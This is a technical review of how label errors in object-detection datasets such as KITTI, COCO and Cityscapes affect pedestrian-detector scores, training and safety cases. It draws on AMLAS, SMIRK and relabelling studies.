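The argument needs evidence that the data requirements are sufficient for training a safe model and that the datasets meet them. AMLAS states that data alone cannot guarantee safety, so developers must also show that the trained model meets its safety requirements. They do this using verification data that a separate team collects and hides from them. If the developers saw the images on which the model fails, they could fix those particular failures without making the model any more reliable.

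This structure makes assumptions visible, but it does not test whether a given data defect causes misses. To show that label quality matters, AMLAS cites a study in which a model for eye disease made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote. That brief account leaves unclear whether the new labels improved the model or only the standard for judging it.

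It is easier to check that a dataset covers every combination of conditions than to use that coverage to estimate error rates. One AMLAS example has 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. A dataset with one image of each would have no empty combinations, but it would provide almost no information about the model's error rate in any of them.

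### What SMIRK's safety case shows

SMIRK is a good test of the method because Borg and colleagues published the whole safety case and kept the task simple. The simulated car drives on a rural road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a camera-based detector checks whether it is a pedestrian. A second network, an anomaly detector, rejects objects that look too different from the training images, so the car does not brake for a traffic cone.

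The simulator generates labels from the pixels that belong to the pedestrian, so the accuracy requirements are realistic here. On real streets, one overlooked pedestrian would violate the rule that every pedestrian has a correct label. The rule on box size is more practical because it allows a box to be up to 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that fits. A box that is 10% too wide and 10% too tall still has an IoU of 1/1.21, or 0.83, with the ideal box.

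Completeness was harder to achieve. The full dataset includes every expected type of pedestrian, but the training portion has no children or road workers. The team separated the pedestrian figures on purpose, so that the final test would use people the detector had not seen. This makes the test more demanding, but the training data therefore do not meet a requirement that the full dataset meets.

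The lack of a road worker in the training data may have affected the anomaly detector. In the final test, the system missed 54 images of the male road worker without the detector and 2,600 with it. He accounted for 92% of the misses the detector added. The businesswoman was also new to the system, but the detector added only 13 misses for her, so novelty alone does not explain his. His work clothes may have been too unlike the clothes in the training data. Retraining the detector with a road worker among the figures would test this.

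These misses also affect the conclusion of the safety case. One requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the system misses a pedestrian in at most one image, so 1% of sequences may fail. Borg and colleagues use a limit of 3% in their results and count the requirement as met, but the complete system failed in 2.3% of sequences, which exceeds the original limit.

### Numerical limits and the law

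The data stage of AMLAS sets no maximum share of wrong labels, and neither Abbaspour and colleagues' account of ISO/PAS 8800 nor Borg and colleagues' account of ISO 21448 mentions one. SMIRK's 10% limit applies to the size of a box, not the number of errors. SMIRK also requires correct labels for all pedestrians, so its limit on wrong pedestrian labels is in effect zero.

Limits on label errors would make more sense for individual slices than for a whole dataset, because the overall error rate can be low even when the rate for distant pedestrians is high. Developers can check these limits with moderate effort. If reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen labels from a slice, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its labels are wrong. Missing labels take more work, because reviewers have to search the images for objects without a box.

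Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for high-risk AI systems but sets no percentage threshold. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. Among perception systems, the duty covers medical-imaging models that need third-party assessment as medical devices, and certain listed uses, such as remote facial identification and safety components in road traffic management.

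An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 10 does not apply directly to pedestrian detectors in cars, which fall under EU vehicle-approval law. The Act only obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing new rules under that law.

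## How many labels are wrong, and what wrong test labels hide

To find out how many labels in a dataset are wrong, someone has to label the images again and compare the two sets of labels. Penquitt and colleagues did this for four public datasets, COCO, Pascal VOC and the street-scene datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. They paid annotators in India €4.50 an hour for 5,000 hours of work, or about €22,500 in wages. They then scored existing detectors against both the old and the new labels to see how much published scores depend on the labels used.

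### Labelling four datasets again

The team split the work into three small tasks. First, annotators placed a point on every object that might belong to a given class. Three people checked each image in turn and added any points missing from those already there, even if they were unsure. Next, two people drew or corrected a tight box around each point. Finally, at least 11 people chose a class for each box or said they could not tell, and doubtful boxes collected up to 44 votes. The votes form a soft label, which gives each class a probability. If nine of 11 people see a van and two see a car, the label is 82% van and 18% car.

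The team counted errors in the original labels under two settings. The loose one includes every object whose most likely class has a probability of at least 50%. The strict one includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 80%. The percentages compare the number of errors with the number of original labels:

| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | Missing (loose) | Missing (strict) | Misplaced (strict) |
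|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 (+60%) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 (+40%) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 (+9%) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 (+5%) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Penquitt and colleagues' conclusion that missing boxes are the main kind of error in all four datasets holds only in the loose setting. In the strict setting, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes, where annotators only added objects to the existing training labels. Annotators mostly overlook small or ambiguous objects, and with large, clear ones they more often misplace the box. Wrong classes are rare, at 2.6% or less in every dataset.

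A misplaced box lowers a test score as much as a missing one. The team calls a box misplaced if its IoU with the new box is between 0.1 and 0.5. A detector that draws the new box exactly therefore fails the usual IoU threshold when scored against the misplaced box, and its correct detection counts as two errors.

The new labels have errors too. Three experts searched a sample of images from each dataset for objects without a box. On KITTI, the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects, and the new ones missed 11.6%. The team also reviewed 849 original KITTI boxes that had no counterpart in the new labels, and found that 594 of them marked objects that belonged in the dataset.

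On COCO, the experts counted about 7.8 objects per image, while the annotators' new labels contain 10.3. The counts probably differ because some people label a pile or crowd as one group and others label each object in it. The new COCO labels have more than five times as many carrots as the old ones.

### What counts as a missing label

The 57.4% figure for KITTI is the number of missing boxes (22,710) divided by the number of original boxes (39,597). The missing objects make up about 36% of all objects in the new labels, so the figure does not mean that annotators overlooked more than half of them.

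Most of these objects are also in KITTI's "don't care" regions, where the original annotators deliberately left individual objects unlabelled. The missing boxes there don't affect a developer who excludes these regions from both training and scoring. Outside these regions, 6,650 boxes are missing, or 16.8% of the original count. The number falls to 1,865 (4.7%) with a minimum height of 25 pixels, and to 397 (1.0%) with the strict setting's height and agreement requirements. The strict figure in the table is higher, at 2.4%, because it includes the "don't care" regions.

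So the same two sets of labels give an error rate of 57% or 1%, and the relevant rate depends on the use. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels tall at about 31 metres. The strict setting ignores a person of that height who is farther away. A car at 73 km/h, the highest speed at which the US standard requires automatic braking for pedestrians, covers 31 metres in a second and a half. The strict rate is probably the right one for a parking assistant, but a system that has to brake from high speed needs to detect some of the people the strict setting ignores.

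Some of the differences may also reflect new labelling rules rather than errors. Penquitt and colleagues found no published rules for KITTI or COCO, so they wrote their own after studying the existing labels.

### Overlooked pedestrians in KITTI

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), was more careful but relabelled only the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. The researchers collected 48 votes per box on average and, in a check of 200 images, estimated that their new labels missed about 0.5% of pedestrians.

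The original labels for these images contain 896 pedestrians. Annotators had overlooked between 42 and 683 more, depending on the definition. The study reports that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels are missing or inaccurate. This figure covers only people at least 25 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions, whom the voters recognised as pedestrians with a probability of at least 80%. Among them there are 97 overlooked people and 109 misplaced boxes, which makes 206 errors, and 206 / (206 + 896) is 18.7%.

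"At least" is a little too strong, because the study also includes a stricter case. With a minimum height of 40 pixels, 129 errors remain, and the same formula gives a rate of 12.6%. Without any of these restrictions, the rate is 49%.

### Other driving datasets

Checks of other driving datasets also found many errors, but they measured different things, so their error rates are not comparable. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes in a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Many of the affected objects were close to the car and clearly visible, so small size does not explain every omission. In 2020, the software company Roboflow checked 15,000 images in a dataset from the online school Udacity and found problems in about a third of them, including hundreds of pedestrians without labels. A single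 error makes a whole scene or image count as faulty, so these rates are much higher than the share of wrong labels.

Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues (2023), in *LMD*, searched for errors in the lidar labels of nuScenes. They trained a small model to judge whether a detector's box is correct, using 90 properties such as the number of laser points inside the box and how strongly they reflect. If the model gives a box a high probability of being correct but no label matches it, a person checks the labels there. Of the 100 most suspicious cases, 43 were real label errors. The error rate across nuScenes must be far lower, because the method selected the cases most likely to be wrong.

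### Old scores against new labels

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against the original and the new labels of all four datasets. RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN had trained on each dataset's original labels. The other three are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt names and had not adapted to the labelling habits of these datasets. The scores are AP as the COCO benchmark defines it, and the new labels include only objects with a class probability of at least 80%:

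| Detector | KITTI, old | KITTI, new | Cityscapes, old | Cityscapes, new | COCO, old | COCO, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 | 52.4 | 47.2 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 | 51.7 | 47.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| YOLOv8-World | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
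| OWL-ViT | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 28.7 | 28.6 |

On COCO, every detector's score falls, by at most 5.2 points, and only detectors next to each other in the ranking change places. The added objects are mostly small and hard for all the detectors to detect. If every detector loses a similar amount, the order stays the same. Pascal VOC shows the same pattern, so the old labels of these two datasets are probably good enough for ranking detectors.

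The study's statement that rankings remain "largely stable" holds less well for the driving datasets. With the new labels, Grounding DINO moves from fourth place to second on Cityscapes and from fourth to first on KITTI. A developer who chose a detector by its score on the old KITTI labels would have rejected the detector that scores best on the new ones.

Missing labels can't fully explain the drop on KITTI. RT-DETR falls from 80.2 to 44.4 on large objects, although the original annotators missed few of these. The way people drew boxes and assigned classes must have changed too. Retraining RT-DETR on the new KITTI labels supports this, because it raised AP by 34.1 points on the new test labels and lowered it by 44.0 on the old ones. The detector had learned whichever labelling style it was given, and many boxes that are correct under one style count as wrong under the other.

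Penquitt and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the detectors overfit to the original labels and never properly learned the task. They also point to Grounding DINO, which was trained on neither set of KITTI labels and matches the new set better. Its AP on large objects rises from 36.2 with the old labels to 67.5 with the new ones. This is good evidence that the new labels are closer to what an outside observer would draw, but weaker evidence that the old ones are wrong, because Grounding DINO and the new annotators may follow the same everyday conventions about where an object ends and what to call it. KITTI's images also come from video, so near-copies of the test images in the training set may have helped the other detectors match the old labels.

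Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had described a similar reversal in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. On the ImageNet pictures whose labels they corrected, some small networks did better than large ones that had scored higher on the original labels. A large network can learn the annotators' systematic mistakes, and repeating them raises its score on a test set that contains the same mistakes. Their test sets were for classification, where every example has a label, so the study could not measure the effect of missing boxes.

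### Finding the errors automatically

Relabelling everything is slow, so several methods use a detector to suggest likely label errors. The software runs the detector on the labelled images and lists the boxes that disagree with the labels, then a person reviews the most suspicious ones. Schubert and colleagues found 96 real errors on KITTI this way, not counting "don't care" regions, and 47.5% of the suggestions were right.

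A good hit rate at the top of the list is a poor guide to how many errors remain further down, and software of this kind can't suggest a pedestrian that its detector misses. The KITTI pedestrian study could measure the remaining errors because it had an almost complete set of labels for comparison. Among people at least 25 pixels tall, the dataset contained 330 missing or misplaced labels. Even at the lowest possible confidence threshold, reviewers found only 186 of them using the detector YOLOX and 260 using Cascade R-CNN, so between 21% and 44% were missed. Without the size limit, up to 66% were missed.

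A more permissive detector misses fewer label errors but raises more false alarms. In the four-dataset study, Penquitt and colleagues ran Grounding DINO with a confidence threshold of 0.01 and listed every box that matched no label. On KITTI, the list covered 99.99% of the label errors, but only one suggestion in 56 was a real error. Sorting the list by the detector's confidence and keeping only the suggestions above the best cut-off worked much better. It found 62% of the errors, and 57% of the suggestions were right. Three methods designed to find label errors did worse than this sorting on all four datasets, though one of them, MetaDetect, did better on three datasets in the strict setting.

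These methods had done well in earlier tests with synthetic noise. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, measured the gap for a new method of their own. They deleted labels, changed classes and added spurious objects, altering about a fifth of the labels in all, and trained a network to find the changes. On Cityscapes, they then compared its performance on inserted and real errors:

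| | Inserted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the test labels | 3,106 | 459 known |
| Share found | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Share of suggestions that were right | 40.2% | 6.6% |
| Average precision | 61.7 | 5.5 |

Much of this gap arises because the real labels contain fewer errors than were inserted for the test. In the test with inserted errors, the network made 4,423 wrong suggestions. If it made as many on the real labels and still found 95.8% of the 459 errors, 440 of its 4,863 suggestions would be right, or 9.0%. So the hit rate would have dropped from 40% to 9% even if real errors were as easy to find as inserted ones. Inserting errors at an unrealistically high rate makes any detection method look more precise than it will be in use.

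The fall in the share of errors found, from 95.8% to 70.4%, suggests that real errors are harder to find. The true share may well be lower, because the network's own suggestions supplied 231 of the 459 known errors. But the list of real errors is incomplete, so some suggestions counted as wrong are probably right. When the team checked the network's suggestions on 200 random COCO images by hand, 41% were real errors.

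### Whether a score reveals missed pedestrians

A published miss rate covers only the pedestrians who have labels. If *m* is the share of pedestrians without a label, *L* the detector's miss rate on the labelled ones and *U* its miss rate on the others, then

real miss rate = (1 − *m*) × *L* + *m* × *U*.

Testers know *L*, the detector's miss rate on labelled pedestrians, but they can't tell from the old labels what share of pedestrians is unlabelled (*m*) or how many of those the detector misses (*U*, also a rate). In the KITTI pedestrian study, which has 896 labelled pedestrians, *m* is 4.5% if 42 people were overlooked and 43% if 683 were. If a detector misses 5% of the labelled pedestrians, its real miss rate is between 4.8% and 9.3% in the first case and between 2.8% and 46% in the second, depending on *U*.

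The lower ends of these ranges assume that the detector finds everyone the annotators overlooked, which is unlikely. People and detectors have trouble with the same small, dark or half-hidden figures, and a detector trained on labels from the same annotators has also learned to ignore some of them. YOLOX failed to find 44% of the faulty pedestrian labels at any confidence threshold. If it also missed 44% of overlooked people, the real miss rate in the first case would be 6.7%. This estimate is rough because the 44% includes misplaced boxes.

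For large, clearly visible pedestrians, the old KITTI labels make the miss rate look moderately lower than it is, though a rise from 5% to nearly 7% is more than the difference between many competing detectors. For distant pedestrians, the published score is almost useless as evidence of safety. A fixed factor can't correct the score, because *U* differs from one detector to the next. Cascade R-CNN found far more of the faulty labels than YOLOX did.

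The remedy is to relabel a sample of the test images before measuring anything. In the pedestrian study, drawing a box and voting on it took about 230 seconds of work, and the annotators produced roughly two candidate boxes for every pedestrian in the final set. At those rates, relabelling the 8,150 pedestrians needed to tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 6% would take about 1,000 hours, or some €4,600 at the wages of the four-dataset study. Cutting this cost is risky. Penquitt and colleagues tried a cheaper version that asked 11 people just one question, whether each box showed a pedestrian, and it introduced several hundred new errors, more than it removed.

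## What label errors in training do to missed detections and false positives

A detector can tolerate many wrong labels in its training set if enough of the rest are right. In *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, Chadwick and Newman (2019) deleted half of KITTI's training boxes at random, and average precision (AP) for cars fell only from 62.9 to 51.8. In other experiments, errors that look smaller caused much larger losses. Most of the disagreement comes from how researchers introduced the errors and scored the results.

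### One type of error at a time

Chadwick and Newman trained a small single-stage detector from scratch on 5,985 KITTI images. Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Noise Annotation*, trained Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, on COCO's everyday photographs. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*, trained the single-stage detector FCOS on AI-TOD-v2.0, a set of aerial images whose objects average 12.7 pixels across. The table gives AP in points out of 100:

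| Study | Error in the training labels | AP, clean | AP, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chadwick and Newman (KITTI cars) | Half of the boxes missing | 62.9 | 51.8 |
| | Half of the boxes shifted and resized | 62.9 | 50.2 |
| | One extra box in half of the images | 62.9 | 58.7 |
| | Wrong classes throughout half of the images | 62.9 | 38.5 |
| Ryoo and colleagues (COCO) | 20% of boxes missing | 37.4 | 36.1 |
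| | 20% misplaced | 37.4 | 35.4 |
| | 20% spurious | 37.4 | 36.5 |
| | 20% with the wrong class | 37.4 | 35.0 |
| | 20% of each type at once | 37.4 | 26.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues (aerial images) | 60% missing, or 60% extra | 15.8 | Less than 2 points lower |
| | 40% with the wrong class | 15.8 | 13.7 |
| | Every box shifted and resized by up to 20% | 15.8 | 11.4 |
| | Every box shifted and resized by up to 30% | 15.8 | Nearly half lost |

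Some of these differences are too small to interpret. On KITTI, adding an extra box to a quarter of the images lowered AP to 56.0, but adding one to half of them lowered it only to 58.7. More errors are unlikely to help, so the 2.7-point gap is probably due to chance. The gap between missing and shifted boxes in the same experiment is even smaller.

A small loss in points can also be a large fraction of a low score. Two points would be about an eighth of the aerial detector's AP, so Zhu and colleagues are a little generous in calling it "relatively robust".

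### Why the studies rank the errors differently

Studies disagree about which label errors harm detectors most. Ryoo and colleagues found wrong classes most harmful, followed by misplaced, missing and spurious boxes. Zhu and colleagues found misplaced boxes most harmful. Chachuła, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022), in *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets*, tested three detectors on COCO and found misplaced boxes least harmful, behind wrong classes, spurious boxes and missing boxes.

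One reason is that the percentages measure different things. On COCO, a rate of 20% means one label in five is wrong. In the aerial images, a box-error level of 20% means every box is wrong, by a random amount of up to 20% of its size. Chadwick and Newman warn about a similar problem in their own results, because they set the deletion rate per box but the addition rate per image. KITTI has about five labels per image, so adding a box to half of the images adds roughly one spurious label for every ten real ones, whereas the deletion test removed five in ten.

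The harm also depends heavily on how far the boxes move. Chachuła and colleagues shifted or resized boxes by 25% and scored the detectors at an IoU threshold of 0.5. A box shifted sideways by a quarter of its width still passes that threshold, so a detector that copied the error exactly would often not be penalised. They note that larger shifts would have done more harm.

*Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) varied both the size of the shift in the training boxes and the share of objects with wrong classes on Pascal VOC. Raising the shift from 20% to 40% lowered AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 75.5 to 59.3. Giving 40% of the objects a wrong class instead lowered it to 66.9. Misplaced boxes can therefore do more or less harm than wrong classes, depending on how far they are shifted. The detector still performed surprisingly well at a 40%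 shift, where the average training box had an IoU of only 0.45 with the correct one. The shifts went in all directions, so they partly cancelled out.

The same percentage error is more realistic on tiny objects. An error of 20% is 2.5 pixels on a 12.7-pixel object, which a person drawing a box could easily make. On a pedestrian 100 pixels tall, it is 20 pixels, which a careful annotator would notice. The loss on tiny objects also comes partly from less precise boxes. At the 20% level, the aerial detector's AP fell by 55% at the strict IoU threshold of 0.75, from 11.2 to 5.0, but by only 13% at 0.5, from 34.9 to 30.2. It still found most of the objects it had found before but outlined them badly. At the 30% level, AP at an IoU of 0.5 fell to 24.3, so the detector was probably missing more objects as well.

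The test labels may explain the remaining disagreement. Chachuła and colleagues inserted errors into COCO's validation labels as well as its training labels. If they scored the detectors on the altered labels, part of the measured harm came from errors in the test labels. A good detector cannot find a spurious box, so each one would count as a miss, which could explain why spurious boxes came second in their ranking. Scoring on altered labels could also explain why they found that errors in 5% of the boxes lowered scores by up to 8.5 points, while Ryoo and colleagues found that no single error type lowered scores by more than 0.9 points at that rate.

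The order in these rankings matters less for a driving dataset than it seems, because the wrong classes that did the most harm in three of the studies are rare in the four relabelled datasets. Missing and misplaced boxes are much more common there.

### Separating missed detections from false positives

AP mixes missed objects with false positives, so most of these scores cannot distinguish the two. Ryoo and colleagues separated them with TIDE, a tool that calculates how much AP would rise if one kind of detector error disappeared. The larger the possible gain, the more that error is costing:

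| Errors in 20% of the training labels | AP at IoU 0.5 | Points lost to false positives on background | Points lost to missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Wrong class | 55.7 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Misplaced | 55.8 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Missing | 57.0 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| Spurious | 57.2 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 20% of each type | 43.3 | 7.2 | 9.7 |

Spurious boxes did not increase the penalty from false positives. As the earlier lamp-post calculation suggests, randomly placed boxes rarely repeat one mistake often enough for a detector to learn it. Real spurious labels are less scattered. Ryoo and colleagues mention annotators who label the truck icon on a road sign as a truck, or a company logo as an apple. A detector can learn such repeated mistakes, so the experiment probably underestimates the false positives that real spurious labels cause.

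Missing labels increased the score lost to missed objects, as the mechanism described earlier predicts, but only from 8.0 to 8.3 points. The team deleted labels at random, so four out of five objects of every kind still had one, and training did not teach the detector to treat any particular kind of object as background.

With 20% of each error type, the four types together lowered COCO's main AP measure by 10.8 points, while their separate losses add up to 6.6 points. If the errors occur independently, only about half of the original labels (0.8³, or 51%) are still fully correct at this rate. With 5% of each type, about 86% are correct, and the combined loss was 1.7 points, close to the sum of the separate losses. Ryoo and colleagues conclude that the error types act independently at low rates and reinforce one another at high ones.

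Minoguchi, Okayama and colleagues (2020) report pedestrian miss rates directly in *Weakly Supervised Dataset Collection for Robust Person Detection*. They moved a share of a million automatically labelled boxes away from the people the boxes marked, so each moved box acted as both a missing label and a spurious one. The miss rate rose from 23.86% with no boxes moved to 24.81% with 30% moved and 38.62% with all moved.

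These figures make pedestrian detectors look more tolerant of label errors than they are, because the wrong boxes were only in the pretraining data. The team then trained every detector further on Caltech Pedestrian, a dataset labelled by people, so even a detector whose pretraining boxes were all wrong could still find most pedestrians. A detector pretrained without boxes, only to classify ImageNet photographs, had a miss rate of 33.9%. Detectors pretrained on boxes did worse than this when all the boxes were wrong, and about as well when 90% were wrong.

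TIDE's figures also leave out the confidence threshold a car uses. Ryoo and colleagues observed that confidence scores tend to fall when the training labels contain errors, and that AP may not show this. If the threshold isn't adjusted, the car could miss more pedestrians than the change in AP suggests.

### Do better detectors tolerate more?

Ryoo and colleagues repeated the combined test on several detectors. The newest was DINO, a transformer-based detector unrelated to the DINOv3 image model:

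| Detector | AP, clean | AP, 20% of each error type | Share of AP lost | Points lost to background false positives | Points lost to missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 26.6 | 29% | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| RetinaNet | 36.5 | 27.6 | 24% | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| FCOS | 36.5 | 29.7 | 19% | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| ATSS | 39.4 | 32.4 | 18% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DINO | 49.0 | 36.5 | 26% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

DINO trained on bad labels scores as well as RetinaNet trained on clean ones. But DINO lost more points to bad labels than any other detector in the table, and a larger share of its score than FCOS or ATSS. The paper's conclusion that detectors have become more robust to label errors as they have improved is therefore true of the final score, but not of the number of points lost. A developer can make up for bad labels by switching to a better detector, but would gain more by using good labels as well.

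The large effect of false positives seems to be specific to Faster R-CNN. Ryoo and colleagues suspect that two-stage detectors are more sensitive because their first stage also learns from the faulty labels. A variant that focuses on the training examples with the highest loss did even worse, losing 8.4 points to false positives and 11.7 to missed objects. Wrong labels tend to produce high losses, so this variant trains more on them.

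A newer experiment found larger effects. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* inserted errors into four agricultural datasets, then used software to correct them. Correction raised accuracy 6 to 8 points above the baseline at an error rate of 5%, and 10 to 12 points at 20%. The software detected most missing and spurious boxes but was worse at detecting misplaced ones. A gain of 6 points from repairing 5% of the labels is several times what the COCO experiments would predict. The software may also have corrected errors that were in the datasets from the start.

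### Errors that follow the object

All these experiments inserted label errors at random, but real annotators and labelling programs do not make errors at random. Chadwick and Newman give some idea of how much this difference matters, because they tested a remedy called co-teaching on both inserted and real errors. Co-teaching trains two networks side by side, each learning only from the examples on which the other has a low loss. A wrong label is expected to produce a high loss because it conflicts with the general pattern. Chadwick and Newman applied the selection to individual objects so that one bad label would not remove a whole image.

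On KITTI, with missing, extra and misplaced boxes all inserted at a rate of 50%, co-teaching raised AP from 31.7 to 60.5, close to the 62.9 reached with clean labels. The team then tried it on 17,553 of their own driving images, which an existing detector had labelled. Measured against hand-drawn labels, AP rose only from 30.2 to 32.7. The detector probably missed the same kinds of vehicle repeatedly. A network can learn that pattern, and the omissions then no longer produce the high loss that would mark them as errors.

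Box errors can follow a pattern too. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) notes that boxes are especially likely to be badly placed around small and overlapping objects, but attributes the errors mainly to tired annotators. Its method estimates an average error and shifts the boxes to correct for it. If an annotator's boxes are all slightly too low, a single shift can remove much of the error.

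*Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) studies lidar models that assign a class to every laser point. It describes confusion between similar classes, such as truck and bus, as more realistic than random label changes, but concentrates on random changes as "a principled starting point".

The errors in automatically labelled lidar data can be far larger than those in the image experiments. *Learning to Detect Objects from Multi-Agent LiDAR Scans without Manual Labels* (2025) trains a 3D detector on boxes from an initial detector trained without human labels. At a confidence threshold of 0.10, 92% of those boxes are correct, but they cover only 14% of the objects. At a threshold of 0.01, they cover 48% of the objects, but 90% of the boxes are wrong. Because a high threshold leaves most objects unlabelled and a low one makes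 most labels spurious, the method filters the boxes further before training on them.

### Retraining on corrected labels

Zhu and colleagues could measure the effect of real label errors because AI-TOD-v2.0 relabels the images of an older dataset more carefully. Tested against the new labels, FCOS reached an AP of 14.8 when trained on the old labels and 15.8 when trained on the new ones, so the real errors lowered the score by about 6%.

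*The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* describes a larger test from 2022. Trained annotators relabelled five classes in about 80,000 COCO images and five in 5,000 images from Open Images, another public collection. They added many boxes, 44% more on COCO and 47% more on Open Images, partly because they labelled crowded objects one by one. The study reports that AP fell on COCO and rose on Open Images, but this compares old training and test labels with new training and test labels. To see what the training labels did, the test labels have to stay the same. These are the scores on the new test labels:

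| Detector | COCO, old training labels | COCO, new training labels | Open Images, old training labels | Open Images, new training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 30.9 | 32.7 | 42.6 | 46.5 |
| SSD | 13.2 | 12.6 | 39.0 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv3 | 20.8 | 20.6 | 39.0 | 41.7 |
| EfficientDet | 11.4 | 11.4 | 43.9 | 46.5 |
| DETR | – | – | 39.4 | 42.9 |

On the new test labels, training with the new labels improved only Faster R-CNN on COCO, but it improved all five detectors on Open Images, by 1.3 to 3.9 points. On the old test labels, it lowered the score in all nine cases, by up to 4.4 points. A detector does better when its training and test labels follow the same rules, so part of the gain on Open Images probably comes from matching rules rather than fewer errors.

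Chan and colleagues provide better evidence that new labels can help, though with only 1,449 street images. They relabelled the vehicles in a part of KITTI under three sets of criteria. One set asked the annotator to mark every vehicle a person could identify. The next table compares training on those labels with training on the original ones, using AP at an IoU of 0.5:

| Detector | New test labels: original training | New test labels: new training | Original test labels: original training | Original test labels: new training |
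|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 80.9 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 78.0 |
| YOLOv5 | 75.3 | 84.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 |
| DETR | 64.6 | 75.5 | 66.1 | 70.0 |

Two of the three detectors improved even on the original test labels, which matching rules cannot explain. The study reports a largest gain of 9%, which fits YOLOv5's gain of 9.1 points on the new test labels, but DETR gained 10.9. The YOLOv5 figure may also be unreliable. YOLOv5's published scores are identical on three of the four test sets whether it was trained on the original labels or on a different relabelled set, which looks like a copying error.

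The gains came with 40% more training boxes, many of them around small or partly hidden vehicles. A second set of labelling criteria, which excluded very small and mostly hidden vehicles, produced only 2% more boxes than the original. Training on those labels improved Faster R-CNN by 1.6 points and DETR by 1.8 on the test labels that include every identifiable vehicle. Adding the overlooked vehicles therefore seems to have helped more than redrawing the existing boxes.

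Under the third set of criteria, the annotator only deleted boxes with no visible vehicle, about 6% of the training labels. On the same test, this raised YOLOv5's score by 2.3 points but lowered Faster R-CNN's by 1.3 and DETR's by 3.9. Chan and colleagues suggest that DETR either needs the extra labels or generalises better with some wrong ones. The differences could also be due to chance, because they report only one score for each combination of model and label set.

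Chachuła and colleagues report the largest gains from cleaning, 16% on COCO and 46% on Waymo, but these figures are weak evidence about label quality. Their software changed the labels to match the output of a Faster R-CNN, and they trained and tested another Faster R-CNN on the changed labels. The changes left Waymo with 22% fewer boxes. If the first detector had missed those objects, the second was no longer penalised for missing them. When people reviewed some of the Waymo images instead, AP fell from 31.0 to 23.7.

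### Harm on average and harm to particular objects

The average harm at realistic error rates is probably small. In the strict count by Penquitt and colleagues, 7.3% of COCO's labels were missing, 9.5% were misplaced and 0.3% had the wrong class. Based on the experiment by Ryoo and colleagues, errors at those rates would lower Faster R-CNN's score by about 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1 points respectively, a total of 1.3 points, or 3% of the score. This estimate is rough because COCO already contained errors when Ryoo and colleagues added more, and because the calculation treats real errors as random. The 6% loss from real errors in the aerial images is of the same order.

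A small drop in average recall can hide a much larger drop for one group. Suppose a detector finds 90% of nearby pedestrians and 60% of distant ones, who make up a tenth of the total. If missing labels in the training data cut its recall on distant pedestrians to 20%, its overall recall falls only from 87% to 83%.

There is some evidence that label errors harm the detection of small objects more than large ones. On the relabelled COCO images, training with the new labels raised Faster R-CNN's AP on small objects from 16.3 to 18.8 and left its AP on large objects unchanged. YOLOv3 also improved on small objects, from 8.1 to 9.4, but got worse on medium and large ones, and its overall score fell slightly, from 20.8 to 20.6. SSD and EfficientDet hardly improved on small objects, but they detected very few of them with either set of labels.

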